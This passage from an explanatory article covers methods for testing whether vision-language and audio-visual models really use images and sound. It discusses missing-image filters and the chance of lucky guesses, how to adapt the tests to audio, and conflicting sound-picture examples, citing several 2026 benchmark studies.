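Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74–77% of the questions in the three benchmarks. But the chance of a lucky guess rises with each added model, as it did with each piece of a cut-up clip. Even if all three models guessed at random, the filter would remove 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones, so it deletes many good questions.

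Filtering also makes scores on the remaining questions misleading. Every model answered these questions wrongly from the text alone, so a model that gives the same answers with the image present will score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images on the filtered version of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. It may have been repeating its earlier wrong answers, or the filter may have left a high proportion of questions with wrong official answers. The drop from its original 61.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much that score depended on text.

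*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured this effect with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without images, at least one of five models was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. With five independent random guessers, that figure would be 69.9%. The models may have scored lower partly because they tended to choose the same wrong answers or declined to answer. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time.

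Missing-image scores therefore depend heavily on the question format, and these figures can't show whether newer models rely on text less than older ones. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports results both with and without a correction for chance, which makes such comparisons easier. Better questions also help. On a set of 522 visual reasoning tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. It passed only four tasks on all three attempts without the image, so most of its successes without images were probably luck.

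### Adapting the tests to sound

The missing-image test also works unchanged for sound, if the tester leaves out the clip instead of sending silence. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a fuller version with four conditions. The model always receives the answer options, along with the image and the question, just the image, just the question, or neither. This version would also work with recordings in place of images. A model that picks the right answer from the options alone is probably using a flaw in the options.

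Other tests need changes because sound unfolds in time.

| Test | With images or video | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Altered familiar object | A fifth leg leaves the other four in place | A thirteenth strike of a clock changes the length of the clip or the gaps between strikes |
| Removed background | Software cuts out the dog | Overlapping sounds are hard to separate, so the tester should mix the clip from separate recordings |
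| Repeated input | The number of different chairs stays the same | The number of barks doubles, but the number of dogs stays the same |

A test that adds a thirteenth strike needs control clips of a clock striking twelve at the new length and at the new spacing. Without them, the altered timing might explain a wrong answer. A picture also shows all its parts at once, so the number of legs doesn't affect how long the model must keep a running total.

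Joining a recording to itself is more useful for sound than for video, because we can ask two questions about the same clip that have different answers. If two people speak five times each, playing the recording twice should raise the number of turns from ten to twenty but leave the number of speakers at two. If Audio Flamingo 3, after its training on pulses, counts bursts of sound instead of speakers, its speaker count should rise when the recording repeats.

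However, the sources must be recognisable. Most listeners can tell when the same two voices return, but a second series of knocks could come from the same door or a different one, so a question about the number of doors would have no clear answer.

### When the sound and the picture disagree

Some models take video and its soundtrack together. *CAD* (2026) explains that they usually place the audio and image vectors on a shared timeline. These models allow another kind of paired test. Suppose someone replaces the bark in a video of a dog with a miaow. A model that uses both channels properly should answer "cat" when asked what it hears and "dog" when asked what it sees, while one that relies on the picture will answer "dog" to both questions. With the original soundtrack, the two models would give the same answers, which is why *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) treats conflicting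 examples as the more useful test.

Several experiments suggest that models often follow the picture when it conflicts with the sound. Deference to the user is a less likely explanation here than with false written descriptions, because a picture of a dog isn't a claim about the soundtrack. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) tested models on objects that are visible but silent, and most of the models failed. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a model followed the image on 67 of 260 conflicting examples where two retrained versions of it followed the sound.

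*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. Their internal vectors still contained information about the sound, but the image dominated in the later layers, where the models form their answers. When the researchers blocked the image's influence in those layers, the models largely recovered the ability to describe the sound. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe can provide, because the models themselves used the information.

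However, *C³PO* (2026), which tests conflicts between video, audio, images and text, reports that models often rely too much on text or sound and overlook what is visible. People did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, so the weakness isn't limited to older systems. Gemini also generated the test examples, which if anything should have helped it. Which channel dominates may depend on the model and the question, but the tests differ too much to establish this.

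In *AVI-Bench* (2026), most models did better on some tasks with only the sound or only the picture than with both. A higher score without the sound therefore doesn't prove that the model had ignored it, since the sound may have led the model to wrong answers.

Tests that use conflicting sound and pictures also need matching examples, because a model that always answers "no" when asked whether the two match would be right on every conflicting example. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* found that methods for aligning sound and picture more closely in time changed which answers a model favoured, but didn't improve its accuracy on conflicts.

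Editing can also leave traces that reveal the answer. *AVID* (2026) warns that models can detect mismatched videos from unnatural audio frequencies or badly blended images, without comparing sound and image. Replacing a dog's bark with another dog's, as in the control for paired audio clips, would check for this too, because the video is edited but its sound and image still match. People should also take the test, because lip movements can change which syllable a person hears, and a model that makes the same mistake is at least processing speech as people do.
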